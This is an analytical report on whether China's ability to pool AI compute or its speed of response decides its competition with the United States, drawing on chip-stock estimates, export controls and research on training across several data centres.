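# Whether concentrated compute or speed of response decides AI competition between rivals

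## The question and the concepts it needs

The United States and China build the most capable AI systems in the world. Both need large amounts of compute, the processing power that developers use to train, study and run AI models. Compute comes from accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the United States was on course to have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million.

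On that projection China has about a third as many chips as its rival. One view, which Harithas shares, is that the national total matters less than whether China can pool enough chips in a single project to match the best American models. Another is that the size of the pool matters less than how soon China can start using its chips after an American developer makes an advance. A huge pool that takes two years to assemble may be of little use if the American developer needs only one year to turn its advance into a lasting advantage.

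A government that wants to hold a rival back would act differently on each view. If pooling compute decides the competition, the government should look for very large clusters of chips and worry less about the rest. If speed of response decides it, the government needs to know how many months its rival takes to notice an advance, choose a reply, free up the chips and do the work.

### What developers do with compute

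*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), divides a developer's use of compute into three kinds. Capability research produces stronger models and includes training runs and the experiments that come before them. Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause harm. Inference means running finished models for customers. All three use the same chips, so more compute for one leaves less for the others. In Gan's scenario, a developer at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, which leaves 45 percent for inference.

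Gan assumes those shares, but they are fairly close to what is known about OpenAI. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and development and the other half to serve users. Most of its research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

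In any race, a developer in a hurry can expand its research without buying more chips by shifting compute to it from serving customers. This reduces its revenue, which it may need in a long contest to buy the next generation of chips.

### Why nobody can simply count the chips

Accelerators differ in processing power, so analysts convert counts of them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria uses Epoch AI's method, which divides the peak number of operations a chip can perform per second on 8-bit numbers by the figure for an H100. The table gives the resulting estimates for five chips that China has acquired, with the last column calculated by division.

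| Accelerator | Chips acquired | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 1.00 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 0.15 |

The H20 is by far the most numerous chip in the table, but the 1.5 million H20s together have less than half the processing power of the 650,000 Ascend 910Cs.

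Converting chips to H100-equivalents can misstate how useful they are. Nvidia's H20 has little arithmetic power but very fast memory, which matters most for inference. Zakaria thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving users, although it counts as less than a sixth of one. The conversion probably overstates Huawei's chips. No outsider has thoroughly tested whether they reach their advertised performance, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI therefore expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training where they can get them. H100-equivalents give a fair first estimate of a country's training power, but not of how many customers it can serve.

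Even so, the conversion changes the opening example considerably. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. These estimates, based on customs records and production data as of October 2026, put China at about a seventh of the American level rather than a third. Differences in date and coverage explain some of the gap between the two ratios. CSIS's projection may also overcount China's chips, since it includes 790,000 A800s and H800s, while ChinaTalk finds fewer than 240,000.

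A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia, so this report defines a country's national compute stock as all the accelerators its organisations own or can rent, wherever they are. By this definition, ChinaTalk estimates China's stock at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of some 20 million worldwide. About a million of the 2.8 million are rented abroad, and this is the least certain part of the estimate. The 90 percent range for China's stock is 1.8 to 4.8 million.

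Concentrated compute is the part of the stock that one project can use together for one purpose, and it is always much smaller than the whole. OpenAI, which owns hardly any of its chips, could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. That is under a tenth of the world total, and OpenAI was using half of it to serve its users. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 percent of ChinaTalk's figure for China. The size of one data centre gives an idea of how thinly a national stock can be spread, but it does not settle how much compute a country could pool, because a project can draw on several sites.

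### Export controls and China's place as follower

The leader is the competitor with the most capable AI at a given time, and the follower is the one behind it. Most of this literature treats China as the follower. Its best models trail the American ones by several months or more, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, and its developers are short of compute, partly because they have less money. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

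The other reason for the shortage is US export control. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the US Department of Commerce, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It closed gaps a year later with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia redesigned its products to stay within the limits in force at the time, producing the A800, H800 and H20, and the Bureau later restricted each of those chips too. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for certain chips, so officials now judge applications case by case instead of presuming a refusal. In November 2026 the Bureau extended its controls to rented compute. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies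 access to more than a set amount of processing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit applies to the combined processing power of linked data centres. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a conversion of that limit into about 750 H100s.

According to CSIS, the chip controls are meant to slow China's progress towards very advanced AI by limiting its access to chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 despite the controls, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

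### Four measures of time

People who say that China is "five months behind" usually mean its lag, which is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. Catch-up time, by contrast, is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. Nobody can calculate it from past results, because it depends on what the follower does next.

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced a model called Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) placed it at about 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. That preliminary score fell between those of two American models that had come out 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier, so Kimi K3's lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months.

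To measure catch-up time, the analyst scaling01 used the estimated score of 161 for Mythos Preview, a model the American developer Anthropic announced on 7 April. Moonshot's own trend line reaches 161 on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after the announcement. The trend line for all leading Chinese models reaches it on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. The analyst compares these catch-up times with the lag of about five months.

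The comparison overstates the difference because the lag and the catch-up time are counted from different days. Counted from 16 July, the day the lag applies to, the same two dates are 5.2 and 7.7 months away. Catch-up time is therefore about equal to the lag on Moonshot's trend and longer than the lag on the national trend. All of these figures are extrapolations from scores with wide margins of error.

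Gan's model shows more clearly that a follower's lag does not by itself determine how long it needs to catch up. In the main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, the passage of methods and capabilities from leader to follower by publication, copying, hiring, theft or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). As the follower closes in, it has less left to adopt, so it slows down. If the follower instead has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research alone, it makes up the same six-month lag in 4.4 months, because it has more compute today than the leader had when it did the same work. These figures are model outputs, not measurements.

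A government cannot judge from either quantity whether it can act in time. It needs to know its response time and the response window. Response time is the time from a rival's advance until the government's own resources have produced an answer to it. The response window is the time within which that answer must come to prevent the rival from gaining a lasting or usable advantage.

A rival can answer a new model without building an equally good one. Suppose that on 7 April 2026 Chinese officials had worried that Mythos Preview would be used to help attack their computer networks, and had judged the danger serious from October onwards. Their response window would have been six months. If they could find and repair the weak points in four months with the models they already had, they would have answered in time, well before they had an equal model. If they needed an equal model, then by the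 trend lines it would arrive in December or March, which is too late. The six months and the four months are invented; scaling01 estimates neither a response time nor a window. But the case has four distinct quantities that can't be substituted for one another: a lag of about five months, a catch-up time of 8.6 to 11 months from the April announcement, a response time of four months and a window of six.

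### The test

A response can succeed only if the response time is shorter than the response window. This test applies to any claim about pooled chips or speed, whichever side is responding.

Gan applies a version of it to a leader. Two countries have agreed to pause development, and the follower secretly resumes. The leader must detect this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. It has 12 months to do so if the follower resumes at the start of the pause, but only 8.6 months if the follower resumes a year later, because both countries have kept installing chips and a secret programme could run on more of them. A leader that needs ten months to detect the breach and restart would therefore be too slow a year into the pause, even though the follower's models are as far behind as they were at the start.

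The window is the harder of the two to define, because its length depends on what one thinks the rival could do with its advantage. In Gan's scenario, a follower that breaks the pause on its first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months. After the restart, however, the leader is still first to reach the model's end point, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only reaching that point first matters, the breach did no lasting harm. If the follower could use a temporary lead, for example for coercion or sabotage, the window closed on the day it took the lead. Gan explicitly assumes that a temporary lead is valuable. Other analysts make an assumption of this kind without stating it, and some apparent disputes about chips are really about whether a temporary lead matters.

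Pooled compute and speed can both help decide the competition, since a rival may need a large pool to respond at all and a fast decision to respond in time. A hypothetical job might need 1.2 million H100-equivalents for one month, or fewer for proportionally longer, and have to be finished within ten months. A project with 100,000 H100-equivalents at hand takes 12 months and misses the deadline. With 300,000, the work takes four months. If officials need three months to free those chips, the job is finished in month seven. If they need nine, it is finished in month 13, later than if the smaller project had started at once. A country that can never put more than 50,000 H100-equivalents on the job needs two years, however fast it decides.

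## The argument that one large pool of compute is enough

Barath Harithas argues for pooling compute in a CSIS paper he wrote around the beginning of 2025, when even the figures for the end of 2024 were projections. His figures for the end of 2025, 14.3 million American and 4.6 million Chinese accelerators, are also projections.

His argument that China needs only one large enough pool has four premises:

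- The most capable models come from the largest training efforts.
- A country needs only one developer at the frontier.
- China has enough chips to equip one.
- The Chinese state can get the chips to that developer.

Harithas links capability to scale by citing how fast training has grown. GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips in 2023, and experts he cites expect a single model to need millions by 2030. To argue that one developer is enough, he compares AI with nuclear deterrence, where a state does not need as many warheads as its rival. When he wrote, the largest American training cluster, xAI's in Memphis, had about 100,000 chips, and China had many times that number in total.

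Harithas's evidence for state direction is a 2023 reorganisation in which the Communist Party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission. Its head, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, also leads the group that approves semiconductor mergers and channels research money to companies. Harithas expects this double role to let Beijing move resources quickly.

### What share of China's chips a cluster would take

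A cluster of 100,000 chips would take about 2 percent of China's projected 4.6 million. Harithas expected American clusters to grow to 300,000 or 500,000 chips and later to a million. Clusters of those sizes would take 7, 11 and 22 percent, so even the largest would leave China more than three-quarters of its chips.

This sum wrongly counts an H20 as equal to an H100. Harithas's total consists of 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20s and B20s, and 1.9 million Huawei Ascends. If each group has the same average power as the chips of that kind in ChinaTalk's count, and a B20 is no better than an H20, the whole stock is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. A pool as powerful as a million H100s would take more than half of it. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays figures from Epoch AI, similarly reports that China received about 18 percent of the world's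 AI chips between 2022 and June 2026, but less than 10 percent of the processing power.

Harithas also leaves out, as he acknowledges, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's total compute, and ChinaTalk's estimate for rented chips is larger still. Together they add about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and nearly double the converted figure, so his two errors partly cancel out.

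The table repeats the calculation with estimates for 2026. One of them comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as reported by the Russian technology site ServerNews. It is also 4.6 million, but in H100-equivalents rather than chips, and it includes smuggled and rented compute.

| Estimate of China's stock | Millions | Share for 100,000 | Share for 500,000 | Share for 1 million |
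|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, end of 2025, in chips | 4.6 | 2% | 11% | 22% |
| The same chips in H100-equivalents | 1.9 | 5% | 27% | 54% |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026, in H100-equivalents | 2.8 | 4% | 18% | 36% |
| ChinaTalk's figure with a discount for weaker chips | 2.2 | 4% | 22% | 45% |
| The discounted figure without rented chips | 1.2 | 8% | 41% | 82% |
| Institute for Progress, 2026, in H100-equivalents | 4.6 | 2% | 11% | 22% |

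The discount is rough. It counts Huawei's chips at half their rated power and excludes the H20s, which are better suited to serving users. Slower memory is one reason to mark Huawei's chips down. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as an H100, has 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C and moves data to and from memory 50 percent faster. The conversion leaves out this difference in memory speed.

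By every estimate, China has enough chips for a cluster as large as those that existed when Harithas wrote. But a pool equal to a million H100s might take a fifth of China's stock, or four-fifths if China lost its rented chips and the discount is right.

### Two problems with the paper's figures

The paper contains two totals for China's chips. Harithas gives 4.6 million in the text, and his categories add up to 4.59 million, but the heading above them gives 4.8 million. He puts the American lead at 9.5 million chips, a figure that follows only from the higher total. The difference is too small to affect his argument.

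His comparison between American developers and China's state computing network is less reliable. He expected five American developers to have 2.21 million H100s at the end of 2024. At 4 petaflops each (4,000 trillion operations per second), those chips would provide 8,840 exaflops, or 8.84 million petaflops. The Chinese network's target for 2025 was 300 exaflops, so he puts the American total at roughly 30 times the Chinese one.

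A chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it works with, and Harithas does not state the precision for either side. An H100 reaches about 4 petaflops with 8-bit numbers and a technique that skips zeros, but only about 1 with ordinary 16-bit calculations. If the Chinese target refers to 16-bit calculations, the true gap was about sevenfold. Precision also affects newer comparisons. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without chip exports or smuggling, chips made in 2026 would give the United States 21 to 49 times as much compute as China, depending on whether one rates Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 8 bits or 4.

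### How much compute the two countries have in late 2026

China's stock of compute has probably grown since the spring. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, puts rented compute at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the country's supply, which would make the total about six million. The analysts separately count compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, since frontier training needs large clusters. Rented chips are a third of that compute, so the large clusters would hold about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. The analysts call their numbers illustrative.

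The amount of compute China rents is hard to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents and describes the lower end as far more likely.

Single American companies own pools of compute this large. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, and the five largest American cloud companies together own more than 70 percent. If China pooled every chip it can use, it would have roughly as much compute as Google owns. But Google also has to run its own products and serve its cloud customers.

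Estimates of the overall American advantage in compute differ widely. Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, at nine to one. The Institute for Progress estimates about 16 to one, but only for training compute. The Chinese engineer Wu Hequan gives the United States 46 percent of the world's computing capacity and China 21 percent, or about two to one, as Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026) reports. His figures cover computing capacity in general, which may explain why they show a much smaller gap.

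### A cluster is only part of a laboratory

The arithmetic so far compares China's stock with the chips in one American cluster, but a developer also needs compute for the experiments that come before its biggest training run. Half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development at the end of 2025. That half came to about 850,000 H100-equivalents, more than eight times the size of the Memphis cluster and 30 percent of ChinaTalk's April figure for all of China. Epoch AI calculates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at the same time.

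Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which notes that a shortage of compute makes experiments harder to run. A Chinese project that copied only an American rival's final training run would have to guess at the many design choices the rival had tested, or learn them from the rival.

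Some of that learning clearly takes place. ServerNews reports an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about six and a half months, despite the 16-fold gap in training compute and China's lack of a national pool. So capability can't depend only on the size of the largest training effort. This weakens Harithas's first premise, but it doesn't make China a less dangerous rival, since a follower that can borrow results needs a smaller pool.

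### Customers want the same chips

Whoever builds the pool must take chips from other work or find idle ones. ChinaTalk has also estimated China's stock from the demand side, by adding up the work the chips do. Serving users requires at least 431,000 H100-equivalents and training requires 128,000, for a total of about 560,000. The estimate reaches 2.8 million by assuming that only a fifth of the fleet is working at any moment, while the rest is in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet online.

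The estimate of the total stock depends mostly on that assumption. If 10 percent of the fleet were working, the same demand would imply a stock of 5.6 million chips, and at 30 percent, 1.9 million. Still, if roughly four-fifths of the fleet is idle, a pool could in principle use spare chips without taking any from customers. In practice, some of the spare chips couldn't train a model because they are still in crates, and a few hundred idle chips in a provincial data centre would be of little use unless the project could link them to others.

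Chinese companies are behaving as if chips were scarce. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has told analysts that the company will train its Hunyuan models more slowly and delay updates, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Serving customers will probably also take a larger share of compute in future. The China Telecom Research Institute expects inference to account for 80 percent of the country's computing market by 2029.

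### Whether one developer is enough

A single national project would have to bet on one set of ideas. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer most American investors had never heard of, alarmed them with its model. Even afterwards it had barely 1 percent of the world's compute, according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. A planner who had pooled the country's chips two years earlier would hardly have given them to DeepSeek. Several developers can try different designs and copy what works for the others, which is easy in China because most of them publish their best models for anyone to download, as 80,000 Hours notes in *China's AI runs on American chips*. Harithas himself admits that China might concentrate its bets in the wrong places.

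The comparison with nuclear weapons may hold for only some uses of AI. A small arsenal can deter a large one because a few surviving warheads would do unbearable damage. Similarly, if one copy of a model can find a serious flaw in an enemy's software, a country may not need a thousand copies. But a country that wants AI to do the work of a million engineers has to run many copies of the model, which requires many chips.

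Parrack therefore treats the country's total stock of compute as America's real advantage. More compute lets a country run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel, and put more AI workers into its economy and, if needed, its armed forces. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) took a similar position a year earlier. It predicted that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025, but held that total compute would still give the United States an important edge. The prediction was wrong, but the argument about total compute doesn't depend on it.

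So a rival may need only one well-equipped developer to build a model as good as the leader's, but it needs more than one to use the model on the leader's scale. Much of what governments fear or hope for from AI requires large-scale use.

### Who controls the chips

Harithas's premise that the state can direct the chips is the hardest to support. Most of China's best chips belong to private companies. According to Hindustan Times, observers believe Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, and these companies are also first in line for the best domestic ones. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) are much worse off. They make no profit and have to keep releasing new models to raise money, so a start-up that gave up its chips to a national project might not survive. Ding's authority over mergers and research funds doesn't obviously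 extend to taking computers from Alibaba. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) also criticizes the state's record in allocating chips, citing their inefficient distribution among companies as an example of waste.

The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad sit in much larger clusters than the chips made in China, so they are the easiest to use for one big project, but they are outside Chinese territory. ChinaTalk finds that three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The US government can pressure the owners of such sites and their suppliers. In early November 2026, after American officials had expressed concern, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease to Tencent of 100,000 chips, a cluster the size of the one in Memphis.

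It is unclear how much more it will lose under the November rule on rented compute. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as the software that picks the next video in an app, and the Commerce Department will decide what qualifies. ByteDance is probably the main customer of the company that runs the two largest Johor sites.

### What China has done to pool compute

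In 2022 China began to connect its data centres into what Harithas calls the National Unified Computing Power Network, which he compares to an electricity grid. Other sources translate the name differently, and several related programmes overlap with the network. Under one of them, "East Data, West Computing", the government has set up eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres across fourteen provinces and regions, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*.

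China's total AI compute has far outgrown the network's old target of 300 exaflops. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that the National Data Administration counted 1,590 exaflops and 42 large clusters at the end of 2025. The state monitored 1,129 facilities through its national platform but could schedule work on only 110 exaflops, or 7 percent of the total. If these are 16-bit figures, that equals about 110,000 H100s, or about what xAI had in Memphis in 2024. Four years after the network began, even that compute was for the general economy, scientific research and government services.

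Larger pools followed in 2026. On 9 July a computing centre in Zhengzhou formally opened with about 100,000 AI chips, the largest single pool of domestic AI compute on the "national supercomputing internet", another state platform. *Core node of national supercomputing network goes online in Zhengzhou* (Wu, 2026) reports that the platform now links 250,000 such chips, but doesn't name the type. If they were all as good as Huawei's 910C, Zhengzhou would have the equivalent of 77,000 H100s and the whole platform about 190,000. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports that China had 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each by the end of September.

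Beijing plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, with Chinese suppliers providing at least 80 percent of the technology, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Lenta.ru's *Партнер России потратит почти 300 миллиардов долларов на развитие ИИ* (2026). American companies intended to spend $725 billion on AI in 2026 alone. In October the party and the government issued guidelines for an integrated national network. A week later the party journal *Qiushi* published an article by the network engineer Liu Yunjie, who wants to join the country's scattered data centres into "one immense supercomputer". He assumes that distant sites can train a model together almost as well as a single site can. He also complains that China has not made good use of its existing capacity.

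Very little of this resembles the project Harithas describes. According to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*, the national network is supposed to give businesses and public services wider access to compute. That spreads chips among many users, whereas a frontier project would have to reserve them for one. None of the announced measures gives the chips owned by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to a single developer. The network could still make that easier later, because the state is learning where the chips are and how to schedule work on them.

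A secret project is also possible. Harithas expects China to hide its largest clusters, for instance in aluminium smelters, which use so much electricity that they would disguise the chips' consumption. He thinks the United States might not discover a major Chinese advance until one or two years later. Public announcements therefore can't rule out a secret pool, but Alibaba or ByteDance could hardly lose hundreds of thousands of the best chips without their customers noticing.

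### Centralisation in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes what would happen if Beijing pooled China's AI chips. In the scenario, China has 15 percent of the world's AI compute. It starts concentrating its chips in 2026 and puts two-thirds of them, or 10 percent of the world total, into one national effort. American compute stays divided among competing companies. The AI Futures Project still expects the leading American company to have 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute by 2026 or 2027, because it thinks companies are more likely to concentrate their chips than to disperse them. That company would then have one and a half to two times as much compute as the Chinese project.

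Like Harithas, the scenario assumes that the compute in a single project is what matters. It reaches a different result because the American leader's pool grows as well. Pooling brings China close to the front but doesn't put it ahead.

Real-world estimates suggest that China would have had enough compute for a first-rate laboratory in the spring of 2026 if its government could have pooled two-thirds of the country's chips. Two-thirds of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100-equivalents is almost 1.9 million, more than twice what OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025. The remaining 930,000 would comfortably cover the 431,000 that Chinese users need on the demand-side estimate. But OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it did so again in 2026 and the share used for research stayed the same, OpenAI would end the year with 3.4 million H100-equivalents for research alone, more than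 the 3.1 million that China would get by pooling two-thirds of the Institute for Progress's higher figure.

### When the minimum rises to millions

Harithas himself expects pooling to work only while the largest clusters have some hundreds of thousands of chips. At that scale, China can assemble competitive clusters from smuggled chips, weakened Nvidia chips and Huawei chips. He thinks this approach will fail once a single model needs millions of chips, which he expects by 2030 if current trends continue.

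The largest data centres in 2026 have close to the processing power of a million H100s. American data centres are reaching a gigawatt of power and have hundreds of thousands of accelerators, according to Brookings. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents ran on about 1.9 gigawatts, so a one-gigawatt site with similar chips would have the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s. It would contain far fewer chips than that, because one new chip does the work of several H100s.

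The biggest sites known to be planned in China are comparable in size. Envision, a green technology company, opened a campus in Ulanqab in August with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. Planned capacity is a poor guide to how many chips are running there now.

The strategy fails if the minimum number of chips grows much faster than China's stock. A minimum of several million chips isn't enough to defeat it, because the stock is growing too. The Institute for Progress projects that China's stock will rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, or 1.9 times. Suppose this pace continues and a frontier project needs a million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. If the project's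 requirement also triples every year, it takes 34 percent of China's stock in 2027 and 84 percent in 2029, and in 2030 it exceeds the stock. If the requirement only doubles each year, it reaches 16 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about 26 percent of the stock.

These are illustrations, and the second uses assumptions favorable to China. The Institute for Progress made its projection before the November rule, and 2.8 million of the 8.8 million H100-equivalents it projected for 2027 are foreign cloud compute. Without rented chips, the stock would grow by a factor of 1.7, from 3.6 million to 6 million. At that pace, a requirement that doubles every year would take up 58 percent of China's chips by 2030.

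## Whether the chips must be in one place

In his argument for pooling chips, Harithas doesn't separate putting them under one project's control from putting them at one site. His American examples, such as xAI's cluster in Memphis, are single sites, while China's chips are spread across more than a thousand facilities. If a frontier model has to be trained at one site, China has to build one and move chips there. Otherwise, the government could form a pool by ordering the owners of existing data centres to work on the same job.

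Harithas concedes in the CSIS paper that the single-site assumption may not hold. He mentions reports that China already trains models across several data centres, but thinks this approach would require breakthroughs in methods that let chips update a model without waiting for each other.

### How training ties chips together

Current large language models have on the order of a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One chip can't hold them all in memory and would take far too long to train them, so developers divide the work in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism splits each calculation across a group of chips, which constantly swap partial results. Pipeline parallelism assigns each group some of the model's layers, and each group passes its output to the next. Data parallelism runs complete copies of the model on different parts of the same batch of text.

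With each batch, every copy works out how its parameters should change. The copies average these changes, apply the average and start the next batch with identical parameters. Since no copy can continue until the average arrives, the slowest chip or link limits the speed of the run, and a single broken chip can stop it.

A single site keeps the fastest links short and technicians close to the chips, which break often. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours (cited in Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Many repairs are manual, such as cleaning dust off a fibre or plugging a connector back in.

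### Sending one update between cities

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a hypothetical run in which 23 data centres in the eastern United States train one model over a 4,800 km ring of optical fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each parameter's change takes 16 bits, so one update is about 1.15 petabits (1,150 trillion bits). The sites together need 4.8 seconds to process a batch.

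The table shows how long it takes to send the update over four kinds of link, and how much this lengthens training if all the chips sit idle during the transfer. The link capacities come from Epoch AI, and the other figures are calculated.

| Link | Capacity per second | Time for one update | Added time, exchange after every batch | Added time, exchange after every 24 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
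| All network ports of the smallest site | 44 petabits | 0.03 seconds | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Dedicated fibre between sites | 6 petabits | 0.19 seconds | 4% | 0.2% |
| One transatlantic cable | 0.2 petabits | 5.8 seconds | 120% | 5% |
| Business internet connection | 10 gigabits | 32 hours | 24,000-fold | 1,000-fold |

Light takes another 24 milliseconds to travel the ring, which brings the exchange over dedicated fibre to about 220 milliseconds and the delay to just under 5 percent. Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

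The last column shows the effect of exchanging updates less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of batches and then shares only the accumulated change. With an exchange every 24 batches, a link with the capacity of a single undersea cable would be enough. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the merged update is less accurate. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss of quality as the tradeoff for exchanging updates less often.

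Epoch AI's favourable result for exchanging updates after every batch depends on very large batches. It assumes 1.1 billion tokens (fragments of words) per batch, a figure extrapolated from research on how large batches can usefully get. DeepSeek used at most 63 million for its V3 model. The 23 sites would finish a batch of that size in about 0.27 seconds, so a 0.22-second exchange after each one would lengthen the run by about 80 percent. Developers who can't use very large batches would have to exchange updates less often.

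### What developers have shown so far

Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI reports both cases but doesn't say how much the distance slowed training. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which a manager describes in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* as "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft is describing its own product, and it doesn't give an efficiency figure either. But it has spent heavily on the idea. The analyst Dylan Patel, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, puts its contracts with fibre companies at more than $10 billion.

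The most detailed public results are for small models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Google of a version of DiLoCo in which groups of chips never wait for each other. A central program collects pieces of their updates and leaves out any group that is late. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for conventional training, and needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The method also matched conventional training at 9 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

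They also simulated hardware failures. With 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, their method kept the cluster doing useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for conventional training. That failure rate is high, since Meta's figures imply one interruption per chip in almost six years. At Meta's rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 200,000 do at the simulated rate, and with that many failures conventional training does useful work between 80 and 88 percent of the time. So the new method's advantage in reliability is probably much smaller than the 88 and 58 percent figures suggest.

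Another experiment by the same team matters more for a country whose chips are often idle. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters and quadrupled the number of chip groups for half the work, as if spare chips had become available at night. Training took 62 percent of the usual time, which is the best possible result with that many extra chips. Conventional training took 80 percent, because it loses time whenever chips join or leave.

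Nobody has publicly shown that these results hold for a model with a trillion parameters. *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a method for models above 100 billion parameters, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research in which low-communication methods worked better as models grew. But *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) warns that distances of tens to hundreds of kilometres can significantly reduce the share of time chips spend computing, while Epoch AI considers the fibre delay negligible. The disagreement is probably about how often chips exchange data. A hundred kilometres adds half a millisecond, which is trivial if chips exchange data once every five seconds but substantial if they do so hundreds of times per batch.

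Chinese researchers are working on the same problem with Chinese hardware. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) describes training across data centres on Huawei's Ascend system, with the model's layers divided between sites. *CrossPipe* (2025) also finds this division the most practical for distant sites. Zhang's method cut the time chips spend waiting for work from other layers by up to 79 percent, but this doesn't show how the system compares with a single site.

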